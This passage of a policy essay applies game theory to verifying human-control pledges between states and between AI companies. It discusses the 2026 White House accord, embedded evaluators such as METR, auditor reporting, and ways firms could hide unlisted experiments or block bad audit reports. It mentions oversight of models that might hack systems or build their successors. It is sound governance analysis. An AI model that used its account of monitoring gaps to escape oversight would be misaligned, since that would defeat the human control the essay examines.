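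If the two numbers are exchanged, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 10q from holding back and 2q + (1−q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so verification would need to provide very little reassurance.

Another of their examples requires much more certainty. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if verification reduced the risk from China below 10 per cent, so it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China was holding back too.

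Katzke and Futerman disagree with Gan about whether a state would cheat if it were certain that its rival was complying. In Gan's game it would, because a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and cooperation only 2.5. Katzke and Futerman's model fits better if governments see their own projects as the main danger, while Gan's fits better if they expect to control what they build.

Governments may also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number was a technical finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

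Katzke and Futerman expect the development of superintelligence to require huge data centres that other states could easily observe, unless developers learn to spread the work over many sites or need far less computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024) take that possibility more seriously in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think secret data centres may be hard to find and recommend tracking specialised chips instead. They say most of the methods they examined need years of further research, but inspectors could start visiting known data centres and counting chips immediately.

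Human control over weapons lacks these advantages. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and AI will spread through both. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones. Counting chips or data centres would not show whether a particular drone waited for an operator's command. Whistleblowers might reveal this, and Scher and Thiergart consider them useful for checking many kinds of claims about AI.

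The trust dilemma may still describe the Lima statement well. A government has its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, since a machine's mistake could destroy its country too. States can respect a rule without verification, and Gubrud and Altmann give the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as examples. Autonomous weapons that react faster than an enemy's operators offer a much larger military advantage than either of those weapons, so a state may want to use them even if it is certain its rival will not.

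## Human-control pledges between AI firms

An AI company can break a promise about human control less visibly than an army can, because much of the work happens inside its own offices and data centres. If a company promises that people will direct its AI research but then lets its models choose the experiments, its rivals may notice only that its next model comes out sooner than they expected. Better researchers or more chips could also explain the early release.

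### General safety promises and promises about control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

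1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The four layers are general safety promises. They require people to supervise the models but do not reserve any particular decision for a person. A company could let its models design and train their successors and still honour all four. The layers do not mention autonomous weapons or military contracts. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed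 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories met government officials on 3 December and set their first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date.

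Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already gone further on outside checks. Its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). These outsiders have access like that of employees, "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Embedded evaluators could check a human-control pledge, but a company can admit them without making one.

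*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a human-control pledge between AI firms. It proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. However, a speed limit would not require a person to be in charge, and a company could develop AI quickly even with a person approving every step.

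A human-control pledge would have to name the decisions reserved for people, such as approving every large training run. A military contract could require a person to choose every target, but rivals would rarely see the contract, and checking compliance would be as hard as it is for a state's pledge.

### Who reads the auditor's report

Economists built their cartel models for prices and sales, not for promises about AI research. What follows applies them by inference, with illustrative numbers.

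Suppose the six signatories make the same human-control pledge and each watches the other five, with signals that are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Those 30 signals would produce about 1.5 false suspicions per period even if every firm complied, and a firm with a suspicion would not know whether anyone shared it. If a single auditor published a finding on each firm with the same error rate, a false alarm would occur only about once every three periods. All six would see at once which firm it concerned and could respond to that firm alone.

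The accord does not create a public signal of this kind. Each auditor reports to the board committee of the company that hired it, and the four layers do not require anyone to show the report to rivals. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. So even if all the companies published their reports, one auditor's "pass" might mean much less than another's.

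In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, although Anthropic can insist on redactions in areas such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that evaluators with a middle tier of access can also publish freely, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission.

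A company's right to block publication of an audit report can remove most of the report's value to rivals. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has broken its pledge, and an auditor finds 80 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor publishes freely, a bad report proves a breach. But suppose the company blocks bad reports, and half of the good ones also fail to appear because of delays or trade secrets. A missing report then raises the probability of a breach only from 10 to 17 per cent. If good reports always appeared on a fixed date, a missing report would also prove a breach.

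Rivals could compare findings most easily if the same evaluator worked at every company, but companies might then share less with it. Anthropic generally withholds details of its models' architecture from its evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six evaluators cannot even share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A check on human control should require access to fewer trade secrets than a full safety assessment, since the evaluators would only have to publish whether a person made the decisions the pledge covers.

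### What a company could leave out

To support that finding, a company would have to give the evaluators a list of the decisions it reserves for people and a record of who took each one, and show that the record was complete. Auditors can check recorded approvals much more easily than they can rule out unlisted experiments, just as a cartel's auditors could verify an invoice but not the absence of other sales. To look for unlisted experiments, they could compare the computing time used by the listed ones with the total used by the company's chips. Large unlisted experiments would leave a gap, though small ones might not.

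Amodei has acknowledged the problem of selective reporting. Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedded evaluators, who can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

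Some security specialists doubt that METR's team is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He adds that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is weaker against a narrow pledge than against a general safety assessment, because six people could check a random sample of approvals.

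Firms would find it harder to judge whether a researcher's approval meant anything, as with officers who come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A researcher who approves 500 experiments in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each.

### A pause that depends on a lead

Companies can also make their restraint depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

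Amodei's later essays do not defend this change directly, but they explain why he opposes stopping in general. He argues that a developer who stops may leave AI to authoritarian governments, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In a July 2026 joint statement, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (cited in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

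Game theory supports part of this reasoning, since cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also depends on each player holding back only if the other does. A firm that pauses whatever its rival does gives the rival no reason to hold back.

But players in those models respond to evidence of the other player's conduct, while Anthropic's decision to pause depends on whether it leads the race. A rival's pause would not bring Anthropic any closer to pausing unless the rival also fell behind. If two equally advanced firms both followed this rule, neither would pause, because neither would have a lead, even if both would have preferred a joint pause. They would need a separate agreement to pause together, which is roughly what Amodei proposed in September as the second step of his plan.

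A lead is also hard to measure. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, a firm that judged its rivals by their released models might overestimate its lead. A firm that allowed for hidden progress might never believe it had a lead, and outsiders would have difficulty proving it wrong.

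The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry towards better safety practices also makes others race harder towards superintelligence. He considers the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the benefit does not justify the race.

### What a rival could do about a breach

A firm that discovered a breach could retaliate by automating more of its own research, but this threat has the same weakness as a state's threat to join a dangerous race.

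The quota cartels had a milder penalty, since a firm that sold too much had to buy from the others. The closest equivalent for AI companies might be to make a company found to have broken its pledge delay its next release while its rivals carried on, so that they gained some of what it lost. Suppose a breach saves a company one month of development, and the auditor catches half of all breaches but wrongly accuses an honest company 5 per cent of the time. To deter breaches, the delay must be at least 1/(0.5−0.05), or about 2.2 months. An honest company would lose about three days per review on average, which seems tolerable. None of the economists discussed earlier has modelled such a scheme, and it would fail if automated research gave the company that cheated a lasting lead before the auditor reported.

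Employees and customers could also respond. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This requires no agreement between rivals, but it rewards only practices that recruits can see. They can see whether a company has invited outside evaluators, but not who chose last week's experiments. Thezvi worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

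### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals six days earlier, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down by itself.

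Two firms might each slow down independently, because each expects the other to speed up again if it does. They could behave exactly like two firms with an agreement, and the theory of repeated games does not distinguish between the two cases. In court, however, whether the firms had an agreement can matter a great deal. Common rules, shared reports and agreed penalties would make their restraint more reliable, but would also make it look more like a cartel.

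Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Both may be right about different measures, because a company can invite evaluators and let them publish without consulting its rivals, but it cannot set a joint speed limit or an agreed penalty alone.

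The White House accord has not removed the legal risk. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this "may raise antitrust concerns". The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce competition law, helps lead the government's new task force on AI. His support would not necessarily protect the companies, since private plaintiffs can also sue.

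Competition authorities usually allow companies to share industry totals, but these would be of little use for a human-control pledge, because a report that five of the six companies had complied would not identify the one that had not. Legal risk also depends on the type of information shared. Training schedules and release dates would help companies coordinate how fast they compete, whereas a finding that people had approved a company's experiments would reveal much less about its commercial plans. A public report limited to that finding would therefore probably carry less legal risk than a private exchange of research plans, though this is an inference, not settled law.

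Legislation could avoid much of the problem. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. If a law required human control of specified decisions, a regulator could fine a company for a breach, so its rivals would not have to agree on or carry out a punishment. The regulator would still need evidence of who had made the decisions.
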